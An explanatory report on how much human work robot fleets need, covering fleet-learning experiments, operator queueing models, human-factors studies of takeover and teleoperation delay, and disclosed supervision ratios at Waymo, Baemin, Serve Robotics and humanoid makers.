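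An energy-based policy without teleoperation reached 20.3 successes in the physical test, so much of the gain came from how the policy represents choices. The arms still needed 37 hard resets, about one per success. Each decision took about half a second longer to compute than with an ordinary policy, which would be too slow for many tasks.

### Real fleets that learn together

Recent experiments have put shared learning on larger groups of real robots. *SOP* (2026) describes a system in which robots send their experience to a central computer and receive an updated policy while they work. One test trained a policy to restock shelves, using human takeovers, for three hours:

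| Robots | Minutes to 80% success | Total robot-minutes | Success after three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 174 | 174 | 80.5% |
| 2 | 127 | 253 | 88.7% |
| 4 | 72 | 287 | 92.5% |

Four robots reached the target 2.4 times as fast as one, but they used 65% more robot time to get there. The training was human-gated, so if each robot had its own supervisor, the larger fleet also took more human time. It did end with a better policy. In a separate test, three hours of such training raised success from 57% to 80%, while 80 more hours of demonstrations raised it from 58% to 61%.

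*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning on 16 two-armed robots, so that failed attempts could also contribute to training. Human takeovers were optional. One policy averaged a 95% success rate on eight tasks, including making tea and restocking groceries.

The largest of these experiments had up to 96 robots. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026), Yu, Yu and colleagues first trained policies on demonstrations and takeovers, then let the fleet continue without either. In the second stage, the policy copies only the robots' own successful attempts. When a robot fails, the software takes about three seconds of observations from shortly before the end of the attempt and searches the whole fleet's successes for similar moments, which training then samples more often. With 16 robots packing phones into boxes, this selection raised success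 from 64.2% to 86.7%.

Adding robots helped the second stage more reliably than the first. On the three harder tasks, results from training on takeovers stopped improving or got worse at the larger fleet sizes. Yu and colleagues suggest that people may not have been able to monitor and correct so many robots, though the data also changed in other ways. In the second stage, success at packing phones rose from 86.7% with 16 robots to 98.3% with 96. The starting policy had succeeded in 79.2% of trials, and people steering the same kind of robot in 75%. With eight robots, however, the second stage made the policy worse on two tasks. Time per robot was the same for every fleet size, so the larger fleets had more data in total.

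Takeovers in the first stage of phone packing produced 978 recordings, in which people controlled 58% of the frames. At two to three minutes per attempt, that is roughly 19 to 29 hours of steering. In the second stage, people still had to label every attempt a success or failure, reset the scene and watch for danger. On the day with 96 robots, the fleet made 9,834 attempts in just under seven working hours, or 24 a minute. If labeling and resetting took 30 seconds per attempt, those two tasks would occupy 12 people. On average, 65 of the robots were working at a time. Faults accounted for 1.3% of robot time, so most of the lost time must have come from other pauses, including resets.

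### A queue of a thousand robots

In a hypothetical fleet, a thousand robots each make two requests an hour, and each request takes one minute to answer. Each robot runs for 29 minutes between interactions, so fan-out is 30, and the requests occupy 33 operators full time. Forty operators are enough on average, but if requests arrive at random, about one in five has to wait, and the average wait for those is nine seconds. With only 34 operators, most requests would have to wait, and their average wait would be a minute and a half.

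Now suppose heavy snow triples the rate. A hundred requests arrive each minute, the operators answer 40, and the backlog grows by 60 a minute. The growth slows if robots stop while they wait, because a stopped robot makes no new requests. Even so, nearly 400 robots would be out of action after ten minutes. The number would level off at about 600, and each robot would wait 14 minutes for an operator to start on its request, which takes one minute to answer. To keep up with all 100 requests a minute, the company would need more than 100 operators.

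### When human work grows more slowly than the fleet

If each of $N$ robots makes $q$ requests an hour and each request takes $s$ minutes, the work would fill the time of

$$\frac{N\,q\,s}{60}$$

operators. A fleet that grows tenfold therefore needs ten times as much human work unless requests become rarer or shorter. With 10,000 robots and one-minute requests, two requests an hour would occupy 333 operators. Half a request an hour would occupy 83, and the rate would have to fall to one request every five hours to keep the work at its original level of 33.

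The fan-out model assumes that each robot requests help at a fixed rate, so human work grows in proportion to the fleet. In the Fleet-DAgger simulations, the need for help fell relative to the fleet's output because the policy improved. But the robots did one task in unchanging surroundings, which gave the policy time to catch up. A company that keeps adding tasks or cities may keep meeting new problems. The 96-robot experiment shows that one kind of help can disappear while another stays the same, since each robot still needed a label and a reset for every attempt.

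Lessons also have to transfer between robots. If they do, a large fleet has an advantage with rare problems. A situation that one robot meets once a year will come up nearly three times a day among 1,000 robots, so the developers soon have examples to train on. If every robot has to learn separately, each new one will need as much help as the first. Fleet-DAgger and IIFL assumed transfer by giving identical robots the same policy and task. Yu and colleagues tested transfer on two robots that had supplied no training data and got good results, but these robots were the same model as the ones that had supplied it and did the same tasks. What one robot learns about a glass door may be of little use to a robot in a building without one.

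Even rare requests can overwhelm operators if many arrive at once. When requests are independent, large fleets need proportionally less spare staff. In the queue example, an average of about 33 of the 1,000 robots need an operator at any moment, and this number typically varies by about six, or 17%. In a fleet of 100 robots, the average is 3.3 and typically varies by more than half. This advantage disappears when one event affects many robots. If 300 of the 1,000 robots called in the same minute, the 40 operators would need more than 20 minutes to clear the queue. Those calls would add only 0.6% to the day's total, so the daily average would barely change.

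Hoque and colleagues assumed that robots were independent, that the network had no delays, and that a supervisor lost no time switching between robots. IIFL kept these assumptions. The simulations therefore left out external disturbances that could affect several robots at once and make them call for help together. A shared policy can also cause simultaneous calls, because it gives every robot the same weaknesses.

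Some faults in the 96-robot experiment occurred together. Four robots stopped within two minutes of each other when a computer ran out of memory, and none of them returned that day. The other robots could keep working, but a citywide event can affect most of a fleet, as happened to Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. Better training may reduce how often each robot requests help in ordinary operation without reducing the number of people needed during such an event.

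## Studies of the human operators

A robot fleet's operators can help only if they notice a problem, understand it and still have the skill to deal with it. Psychologists were studying these abilities in industrial control rooms decades before anyone supervised a learning-based robot.

### The ironies of automation

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that this leaves the operator with two jobs that suit people badly: watching a machine that nearly always works, and taking over when it doesn't. The operator also gets less practice as the machine becomes more reliable.

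Bainbridge's main examples were process plants. Earlier studies had found that an experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. This skill fades without use, especially the sense of when and how strongly to act, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running. The first automated plants could rely on people who had once run them by hand, but Bainbridge doubted that later operators would have the same skills.

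Understanding the situation also takes time. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly has to act on much less information. Automation can compensate for a developing fault, hiding it until compensation is no longer possible, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

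Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator. Unknown faults can't be simulated, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of specific responses. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge thought only an automatic response would be fast enough. The paper reports no experiment, but its argument suggests that human work may shrink less than expected as robots improve. The systems that need operators to step in least often may require the most operator training, which could offset some of the work saved by fewer takeovers.

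### Watching for rare failures

Bainbridge cited research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether this applies to automated driving. Participants sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards. By the end they detected 30% fewer hazards than at the start, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and they reacted more slowly. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful. In a follow-up experiment, performance fell by as much as 21% after 40 minutes, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019).

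According to the radio station KTTZ, the participants in this research were students, who had to distinguish vehicles stopped safely at junctions from ones that intruded into their lane. A professional operator has more at stake than a student in a simulator, but also works for much longer than 40 minutes. The wait between failures can also be longer, lasting hours if the robot is reliable.

Bainbridge expected that staging extra failures to keep operators alert would make them stop trusting the machine. An automatic alarm avoids the need for constant watching, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm fails. The detectors that let robots call for help have this weakness, since they silently miss some failures.

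### How quickly people take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time was the time from the alert, or the start of the critical event, to the driver's first intervention. It averaged 2.72 seconds, and the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A car moving at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 38 metres in 2.72 seconds.

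These are some of the average differences between conditions within the same study:

| Change in condition | Effect on mean takeover time (s) |
|---|---|
| Driver has more time available | +1.35 |
| Driver is holding a device | +1.33 |
| Driver's eyes were closed beforehand | +1.19 |
| Driver is doing a visual task, hands free | +0.29 |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 |
| Alert by sound instead of by sight only | −1.41 |

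The figures for closed eyes and sound alerts each come from five or fewer studies. Vibration and sound had the same average advantage over a purely visual alert. A robot should therefore probably not request help only through a message the operator has to be looking at.

Drivers took longer to take over when they had more time, so takeover time partly measures how urgent the situation was rather than how fast they could have reacted. A slower takeover can also be better. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) notes that a rapid first input can still lead to a poorly coordinated manoeuvre.

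The improvement on the second takeover supports Bainbridge's case for rehearsal over the length of an experiment, but it doesn't show that practice still helps months later. Because of this improvement, experiments with repeated takeovers may overstate how fast people would be in their first real emergency.

All but five of the 129 studies used simulators. The averages also don't show how slow the slowest drivers were, and Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions come from the outliers. In the combined data, conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread, so a distraction that adds a second to the average may add several seconds for some drivers.

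### Joining from a distance

Unlike a driver in the car, who can look up and see the road, a remote operator has to work out what is happening from camera images, often without having seen what came before. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes the usual sequence, based on interviews with experts. The vehicle requests help while bringing itself to a safe state, and the operator connects and studies the scene before taking over. The vehicle is probably stationary by then, so the operator has time to assess the scene, though traffic may have to wait behind the vehicle.

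More camera views don't always help. Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, found that people understood a driving scene less well when the display included a rear view. In another experiment, people chose responses to 360-degree videos faster and more accurately with a headset than with a screen.

Cameras also convey depth poorly. *Robotic teleoperation in hazardous environments* (2026), a review, describes the dismantling of a nuclear cooling tower, where fog and wind-induced vibration spoiled the video. Engineers replaced it with a three-dimensional reconstruction from laser scans. Such reconstructions help the operator judge distances but don't convey what the robot is touching.

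Haptic feedback pushes back on the operator's hand when the robot makes contact. This can help the operator detect contact and control force. But if the push arrives late, the operator's hand moves in response to a contact that has already changed, the robot follows that movement, and the two can begin to oscillate. Engineers can prevent this by adding damping, but damping also makes contact harder to feel. Alternatively, the robot can detect slipping and adjust its own grip while the operator works by sight.

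Missing motion cues may matter less, at least at low speed. In *Study on remote driving of vehicles* (2025), researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Delft University of Technology reproduced the vehicle's movements for the remote driver and found no measurable benefit in slow driving. The result could differ at higher speeds, where a driver in the car would feel a skid or hard braking.

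### Delay in steering

A remote driver sees the road as it was a moment ago, and the vehicle responds to each command a moment later. Neumeier (2023), in *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios*, gives a full account of a simulator experiment that Neumeier and colleagues first published in 2019. The 28 participants used a steering wheel, pedals and three monitors. Each drove a slalom course, a winding road and a parking task with no added delay, with 0.15 seconds in each direction, and with 0.3 seconds in each direction. The equipment itself added another 0.067 seconds. These are the median results:

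| Added round-trip delay (s) | Slalom speed (km/h) | Largest steering angle in slalom (degrees) | Winding road speed (km/h) | Parking speed (km/h) | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 38.3 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| 0.3 | 17.9 | 28.0 | 34.6 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| 0.6 | 14.9 | 35.0 | 31.4 | 4.0 | 13.0 |

In the slalom, even the shorter delay made people drive significantly slower and steer more sharply. With the longer delay, they also left the lane more often. On the winding road, only the longer delay reduced speed significantly, and in the parking task neither delay had a significant effect on any measure. Delay therefore does the most harm when the vehicle is moving fast relative to the space it has. In 0.6 seconds, a car travels 3.3 metres at 20 kilometres per hour, but only 0.7 metres when parking at 4.3 kilometres per hour.

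Neumeier concluded that a round-trip delay below 0.3 seconds should be sufficient for skilled, trained operators. The participants were ordinary licence holders, so the experiment did not test this directly. Papers may report delay as one-way or round-trip, and Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer give the one-way figures for the same experiment, 150 and 300 milliseconds.

It is less clear whether a changing delay is worse than a steady one. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) reports earlier research finding that people tolerate small, stable delays better than highly variable ones. Neumeier could not confirm this, but the participants experienced the varying delay on a different road, so the comparison was weak.

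*Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) varied delay and video quality together. Twenty-five people, 21 of them men and most from a university, drove past obstacles such as roadworks and a rolling box. The experiment added 0.1 or 0.3 seconds to the simulator's existing delay of about 0.41 seconds. The larger addition led to more steering corrections but had no significant effect on speed. The estimated crash rate was 2.3 times as high, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 7.6, so the experiment could not establish whether crashes increased. Even the best condition exceeded Neumeier's limit, so the small differences show only the effect of making a long delay longer.

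The same paper proposes heart measurements as an early warning of overload. Its results don't yet support this, because they show heart rate and the time between heartbeats rising together, which is impossible.

The simplest remedy for delay is to drive more slowly, and Neumeier developed an algorithm that recommends a lower speed as the delay grows. Predictive displays instead show the operator an estimate of where the vehicle or robot is now. *Robotic teleoperation in hazardous environments* cites an experiment in which such a display cut completion time by up to 26% under long delays. The prediction can be wrong if something unexpected enters the scene.

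### Delay in advice

When an operator tells a stationary vehicle which side of a fallen tree to pass, the operator's response time usually matters more than the network delay. Half a second of delay adds little to the time the operator needs to look and decide, and it cannot cause the overcorrection that remote drivers show, because the vehicle steers itself. The danger is an outdated answer, since a pedestrian can step into a gap after the operator approves it, and the vehicle then has to detect the pedestrian itself.

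*Guiding, not Driving* (2025) describes an interface in which operators choose commands such as "Bypass from Left" instead of steering. Participants clicked through a prototype during a video call and tried different commands in three road scenarios. This test can show whether people understand the commands, but not whether a moving vehicle would carry them out safely.

Operators can also have a simpler job and still control the route. In *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?*, Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer (2024) had people control a miniature vehicle by entering its path and speed separately. Participants preferred this to a steering wheel, but it took them longer. The extra time would matter little for a vehicle stuck at roadworks, but it could be dangerous in moving traffic.

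### Watching several vehicles

Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, asked 24 people to watch video from fleets of three, five, seven and nine simulated vehicles, for 15 minutes each. Participants had to notice when a vehicle was stuck and pass it to another operator. The screen showed how long each vehicle had been stationary, with a message giving the reason. The border of a vehicle's video normally turned amber after it had been stationary for ten seconds.

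Bogg and Birrell sometimes left out the amber alert, expecting people to miss more of the stuck vehicles. Instead, people intervened more often, both when a vehicle needed help and when it didn't. The alert seems to have reassured them that the vehicle had detected the delay. However, the researchers only omitted the alert in the last event of a session, so the order of events may have affected the result.

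The vehicle's message had the strongest influence on whether participants intervened. They intervened 92% of the time when a vehicle requested help and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not. Relying on the message is efficient when it is correct, but it makes operators poor at catching cases where the vehicle's software has incorrectly assessed the situation. Bogg and Birrell suggest that a vehicle should send a reassuring message only when it is working as expected, and no message when its software is uncertain. This would help with uncertainty the software can detect, but not with errors it makes with high confidence.

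Each vehicle seemed to need help about once every ten minutes, so a person overseeing nine vehicles faced nearly one such situation a minute. If each vehicle got stuck only once a day, the same person would see nine cases a day. The experiment therefore tested busy operators rather than people who had been waiting for hours.

It also did not measure the full effect of switching on performance, because participants handed each stuck vehicle to somebody else. In Olsen and Wood's maze contests and Hoque and colleagues' three-robot study, people solved the problems themselves, and both results suggest that dividing attention substantially reduces performance even with few robots.

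### Differences in skill

Remote drivers also make mistakes on real roads. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) examined 183 cases in Las Vegas in which an in-car safety driver intervened because of the remote driver's performance. The paper recommends targeted training, as well as system improvements to deal with delay and missing physical feedback.

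When a robot learns from takeovers, an operator's mistakes can also affect its later behaviour. If a beginner overshoots and then corrects, behaviour cloning trains the robot to copy the overshoot too. In the simulated pen-turning task described earlier, HG-DAgger lost more than half its score when a weak programmed corrector replaced a skilled one, while RLIF lost about a quarter. The humanoid robot that copied its operators' hesitation shows that the problem also occurs with real people.

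There is little evidence on how much operators differ in this respect. In the Sirius experiments, for example, only one person supplied the takeovers for each task, so the results could not separate the effect of the method from that of the person's skill. Bainbridge's argument suggests that as a robot improves, its operators get less practice, and the few corrections they record may become worse. If so, regular practice would help protect the training data as well as the robot.

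### Shared control

In shared control, the person and the robot act together instead of taking turns. In its simplest form, the software blends their commands:

$$a=\alpha\,a_{\text{person}}+(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{robot}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the person's share of control. If an operator moves a gripper slightly to the left of a handle and the robot's own command points at it, the blend reduces the error. Of the 195 papers that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed, 32 used some form of blending. The most common application was assistive robotics, where the user may be unable to control every movement precisely.

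Blending the operator's and the robot's commands can fail when both are reasonable but incompatible, as can averaging the corrections of two supervisors who disagree. Other systems do not change the operator's commands until the robot approaches a limit, such as a wall or an unsafe force. *Robotic teleoperation in hazardous environments* reports that this approach can reduce mental effort, particularly in tight spaces.

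Copilot corrections worked better than full takeovers in the HandITL experiments, which is some evidence that shared control also produces better training data. Shared control gives operators regular practice, which Bainbridge thought they would otherwise lose. But a person who adjusts one robot's movements throughout a task can't supervise many other robots at the same time.

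## Deployed fleets: how many people they need

Olsen and Wood's volunteers kept about nine simulated robots moving at once in the easiest mazes. Companies now report ratios of 20 or even 40 machines per operator on real streets. These ratios are some of the best public evidence on how much human work deployed robots need, but they depend on which machines and people a company counts.

### Waymo's 70 agents

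On 17 February 2026, Waymo reported that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent. According to the website HumanProgress, Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule.

Waymo's ratio covers the whole fleet, including cars that are parked or charging. Its cars drove more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles in an average hour. If they averaged 15 miles per hour including stops, about 1,600 were on the road at a typical moment, or 23 per agent. If they averaged 20 miles per hour, there were 17 per agent.

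Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or 294 full-time jobs of 40 hours, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. Spread over Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides, this comes to about 1 minute 46 seconds of agent time per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. That is much less than the time a conventional taxi driver spends, which covers the whole ride and the drive to the pick-up.

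The staffing figure rules out routine remote driving, because 70 people cannot steer more than a thousand moving cars, but it is compatible with either frequent or rare requests for help. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* treats the figure as a clue to how often the cars need help. HumanProgress goes further and concludes that they handle the vast majority of situations without human input. Waymo told Senator Markey that advice arrives within seconds on average, according to The Star. If each request took 30 seconds of an agent's time and agents were busy half the time, they could answer about 700,000 requests a week, nearly two per ride. They could also be answering a tenth as many and spending most of their shifts waiting.

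Waymo also said that its cars resolve most of their questions themselves. The cars may therefore send many more requests than they use answers, so anyone publishing a rate would have to specify whether it counts requests or answers used.

Waymo's fleet has grown since February, reaching nearly 4,000 cars in August (Small, 2026, *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*). That would be about 57 cars per agent if Waymo still had 70 agents, but keeping February's ratio would have required about 93. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas with commercial service in September and noted that Waymo keeps its number of vehicles in service secret. Without a new count of agents, outsiders can't tell whether the ratio has improved.

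An average also hides peaks in demand, such as the one during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. Stanford CIS, writing about robotaxis that blocked one another in the city, warns that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can make delays grow beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause.

The 70 agents are also only part of the workforce. Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed a contractor from Waymo's San Francisco depots, where staff clean up what passengers leave behind. Any taxi needs cleaning, but a conventional driver often does it between rides. First responders also remove disabled cars, and city officials and Waymo agree that the company relies on them too heavily, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). No company's supervision ratio includes the hours that firefighters and police spend on this.

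### Seven companies' answers to a senator

Senator Edward J. Markey tried to get the missing numbers by sending 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026. His office reported in March that all seven had refused to disclose how often remote staff help their vehicles. Markey accused the industry of "a stunning lack of transparency" and called for a federal investigation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

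May Mobility's reason, that such rates are not comparable between companies, has some merit. One company may program its cars to request advice before passing any double-parked van, while another lets the software decide. The first would have a higher rate and perhaps a safer service. But a company could still publish its own rate each year under a fixed definition, which would show whether its need for people was falling.

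Tesla was the only company that allowed remote driving. TechSpot's *Tesla admits remote humans can sometimes take control* reports that operators may do this only after other help has failed. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10. Waymo's specialised US team can make a stopped car creep forward at 2 miles per hour, but The Star reports that this had happened only in training.

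The companies argue that advice differs from control because the vehicle checks it. The newsletter Changing Lanes gives the example of a car that cannot tell which lane is closed. A remote agent answers that the left lane is open, and the software compares this answer with what the sensors detect. If the two conflict, the car can request clarification or stay where it is. Zoox told the senator that its robotaxi would not act on outdated guidance that conflicts with reality.

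This check works well against an obvious mistake, such as an agent directing the car into a wall. It is weaker when the car requested help because its reading of the scene was uncertain, since it must then use that same reading to detect the agent's error. Markey's office doubts the assurances because a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information.

Koopman suggests that a Waymo car could be classed as SAE Level 2, driver assistance that a person must supervise, for the few tens of seconds in which it requests help. A company would then have to report the share of driving time its cars spend at Level 2, which would be more informative than the number of agents.

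The survey did produce figures for delay, in milliseconds one way:

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US agents | 150 | – |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 to the agent, 80 back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – |

Markey's office sees serious risks in this range of delays, but the figures are hard to compare. Motional's round trip takes 380 milliseconds, while Waymo's overseas round trip would take about 500 if the link were equally fast both ways. The lack of a figure for Tesla matters most, because its staff can drive the vehicles remotely as well as advise them.

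About half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines and hold local driving licences instead of American ones. No other company in the survey used overseas staff. Moving the work abroad can cut labour costs without reducing the amount of work, so a fall in a company's labour costs would not prove that its cars need less help.

### Baemin's delivery robots in Seoul

Baemin, a South Korean delivery platform, has published more about its trend over time. Since February 2025 its robots have carried groceries from a store in Seoul's Gangnam district to customers up to 2.5 kilometres away. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, gives these company figures:

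| | At launch | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 4 | More than 20 |
| Autonomous distance per month | 56 km | More than 7,000 km |
| Robots per operator | 2–3 | More than 20 |
| Interventions per delivery (launch = 1) | 1 | About 1/8 |

The 99.2% in Lee's headline is a share of distance, not of deliveries. If every delivery covered two kilometres and a person steered the robot for 16 metres of each, the robots would cover 99.2% of the distance by themselves but complete no deliveries without help.

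The number of calls is just as uncertain. If the robots drive 7,000 kilometres a month autonomously and 99.2% is the current share, people account for about 56 kilometres. By coincidence, that is as far as the whole fleet drove by itself in a month at launch. The 56 kilometres could consist of many short interventions or a few long ones. With 14 hours of service a day, the possibilities include:

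| Distance covered per intervention | Interventions per month | Interventions per hour of service |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 28,000 | 67 |
| 20 m | 2,800 | 7 |
| 200 m | 280 | 0.7 |

A single operator would have less than a minute for each call in the first case and would wait an hour and a half between calls in the last. Answering a robot that is standing still, for example at a crossing, might add nothing to the distance.

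The supervision ratio also includes robots that aren't moving. At an average of 4 kilometres per hour including stops, 7,000 kilometres a month take 1,750 robot-hours. The service runs for about 420 hours a month, so on average only about four robots are under way, though probably more at busy times. The operator may be responsible for 20 robots, but most of them are waiting for an order.

The improvement is still substantial. The decline to an eighth is per delivery, so it doesn't depend on idle robots. The number of robots per operator also rose steadily. *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026) reports that one operator handled more than 10 robots in April 2026, about halfway through the rise to 20.

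However, the total number of interventions has probably grown. Monthly distance increased about 125-fold and the average distance per order by 17%, which implies roughly 107 times as many deliveries. With an eighth as many interventions per delivery, people would now intervene about 13 times as often as in the first month. The estimate is rough because the service was tiny at launch.

The number of operators on duty probably fell over the same period. At the original ratio, four robots needed two people, while 20 now need one. If one person can handle 13 times as many interventions as the original pair did, that pair must have spent most of their time watching. 변 confirms that operators at launch had to watch their screens continuously. Lee reports that the monitoring system now assigns an operator a task only when a robot needs intervention.

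Baemin thus moved from human-gated to robot-gated control, and much of the labour saving probably came from that change. It can make this saving only once. When nobody watches continuously, each operator can handle more robots only if interventions become rarer or shorter, or if operators have less spare time.

### Falling rates with no starting point

Serve Robotics operates a much larger fleet, with more than 2,000 sidewalk robots in the United States. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) describes the company's December 2026 announcement of a learned policy that replaces hand-written navigation rules. In its early rollout, the policy reduced supervisor interventions by a third and raised speeds by more than 50% in difficult, crowded places. Zacks reported that Serve's intervention rate had already fallen by 25% in the second quarter of 2025.

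Neither report gives the rate before or after the change. BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery, not the robot* notes that there is no public remote-assistance rate for Serve's deliveries. A reduction of a third could mean a drop from 30 interventions a day per robot to 20, which would still take up much of a person's attention for each robot, or a drop from three a month to two.

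The unit matters as well, particularly when robots become faster. Suppose interventions per kilometre fall by a third and speed rises by half in the same places. Each robot then produces

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1.5=1$$

times as many calls per hour as before. Customers get more deliveries for each intervention, but an operator can't supervise any more moving robots. If the reduction of a third is per hour, the operator can supervise 50% more. Rojas's account doesn't specify the unit, so both readings are possible.

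Like crash statistics, intervention rates depend on what companies count. In a letter, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questions how Tesla counts crashes in safety statistics for its driver-assistance system. Tesla includes crashes up to five seconds after the system disengages, while federal crash reporting uses 30 seconds, so a crash ten seconds after a driver takes over would count only under the federal rule. A company could similarly lower its intervention rate without changing its robots by counting a string of corrections as one event or leaving out answers to requests from a stationary robot.

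Some help comes from pedestrians and never appears in the company's records. Rojas cites a study of online videos of delivery robots that found seven pedestrians pushing a stuck robot. If the robot then drives on, its log may show an uninterrupted autonomous trip. Serve Robotics says its remote operators are available to step in when needed for safety, but that doesn't make clear whether it would count freeing a robot from a kerb.

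### Humanoids in factories and homes

Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage, and some still need a person to control entire tasks. Sacra's *Human Intervention Powers Humanoid Autonomy* explains why the robot maker Foundation does not want to rely on full teleoperation. A teleoperated robot that works three shifts a day needs three operators, as many people as it would take to do the job directly, although the work may become safer or move somewhere with lower wages.

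Foundation instead plans to have people intervene only when the robot has trouble. Its first fleet is going to a car manufacturer, where a stalled robot can hold up the work before and after it on the line. Operators have to respond quickly, so the company may need to keep them available even if calls are rare. The number of staff could then depend more on the cost of a stoppage than on the intervention rate.

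In a home, a delay usually does less harm, but the operator can see parts of the resident's private life. 1X opened orders for its NEO humanoid in October 2025. If NEO can't do a chore by itself, its owner can book a session in which a 1X employee guides the robot remotely. 1X also uses these sessions to teach the robot. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO that month, a person controlled it throughout, and putting three items in a dishwasher took about five minutes.

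1X said that operators could not connect without the owner's approval, that owners could declare parts of the home off limits, and that software could blur people in the video. These measures protect privacy but limit the help an operator can give. If the robot gets stuck in an off-limits room, or while nobody is there to approve a connection, it has to wait.

Booked sessions also take more operator time than the calls that vehicles make. A robotaxi agent may spend 30 seconds on a question, while steering NEO through half an hour of housework takes a person's full attention throughout. With two such sessions a day, each robot would need seven hours of operator time a week, so one full-time operator could serve fewer than six homes, even with perfect scheduling. The service can become much cheaper only if NEO learns to do most of the chores alone.

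### The people who produce training data

Some teleoperators steer robots mainly to produce demonstrations. *Xiaomi Opens a 38B World Model Built to Generate Robot Data* (topicqueue) describes FrodoBots-Mini-4K, a dataset of 14,141 rides on sidewalk rovers. People in 29 countries steered 453 robots for about 3,965 hours, and the recordings are useful only for navigation. That is more than two years of full-time work for one person. The tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations behind Physical Intelligence's $\pi^*_{0.6}$ would take one person at least a decade of full-time work.

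A supervision ratio excludes these hours because they come before deployment. They matter less as more robots use the result. Twenty thousand hours of demonstrations amount to 200 hours per robot in a fleet of 100, but only two in a fleet of 10,000. This favours large fleets that do similar work. A company that adapts its robots to a different job for every customer may have to collect new data each time.

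Interventions can supply some of this data as a by-product. Sacra reports that Figure, Apptronik, Agility and Foundation are all still early in collecting data from real workplaces, and interventions let such companies record rare failures and train on them. Companies rarely separate the hours spent on support from those spent on training, so it is hard to tell how many operators they would still need if training stopped.

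### Experience and expansion

The main reason to expect human work to fade is that robots can learn from the help they get. Coco's *Scaling physical AI for sidewalk autonomy* describes software under development that learns from each teleoperation event, so that the company's delivery robots can later handle similar situations alone. Takeovers improved policies in many of the manipulation experiments, and what one robot learns can benefit the whole fleet. Baemin updates its navigation maps with data from daily deliveries, so when one robot encounters new construction work, the others can avoid the same difficulty. Its robots needed far less help per delivery after less than two years, even though the trips had become longer.

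Optimists can also accept that new problems will keep appearing, as long as each one needs a person only the first few times.

Expansion is the main reason to doubt that total human work will shrink. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they aren't prepared for as the company spreads to 15 US cities and beyond. The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems* reports that Waymo recalled 3,900 cars over problems in construction zones, and quotes a Carnegie Mellon expert as saying that "the more they scale, the more edge cases they'll find." Waymo also starts with much more human involvement in a new country. Its first robotaxis in Munich won't drive themselves, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Have 16 Times Fewer Serious Crashes Than You* (2026).

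Deployed robots may adapt less easily to new tasks than to new streets. topicqueue describes DexVerse, a simulated benchmark with 100 tasks for three robot arms and six robot hands. Leading policies succeeded far less often on any task or robot body they hadn't been trained on. A company that moves its robots from folding towels to packing boxes may therefore need nearly as many demonstrations and corrections for the boxes as it did for the towels.

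Both expectations can be right. Suppose the help a new site needs halves every $h$ months as the robots gain experience. If the company opens one site of the same size every month, its total human work levels off. With $h=6$, it levels off at about nine times what one new site needs.

Now suppose the number of sites doubles every $d$ months instead. A constant share of them is then always new, and the average need per site, relative to a new one, settles at

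$$\frac{h}{h+d}.$$

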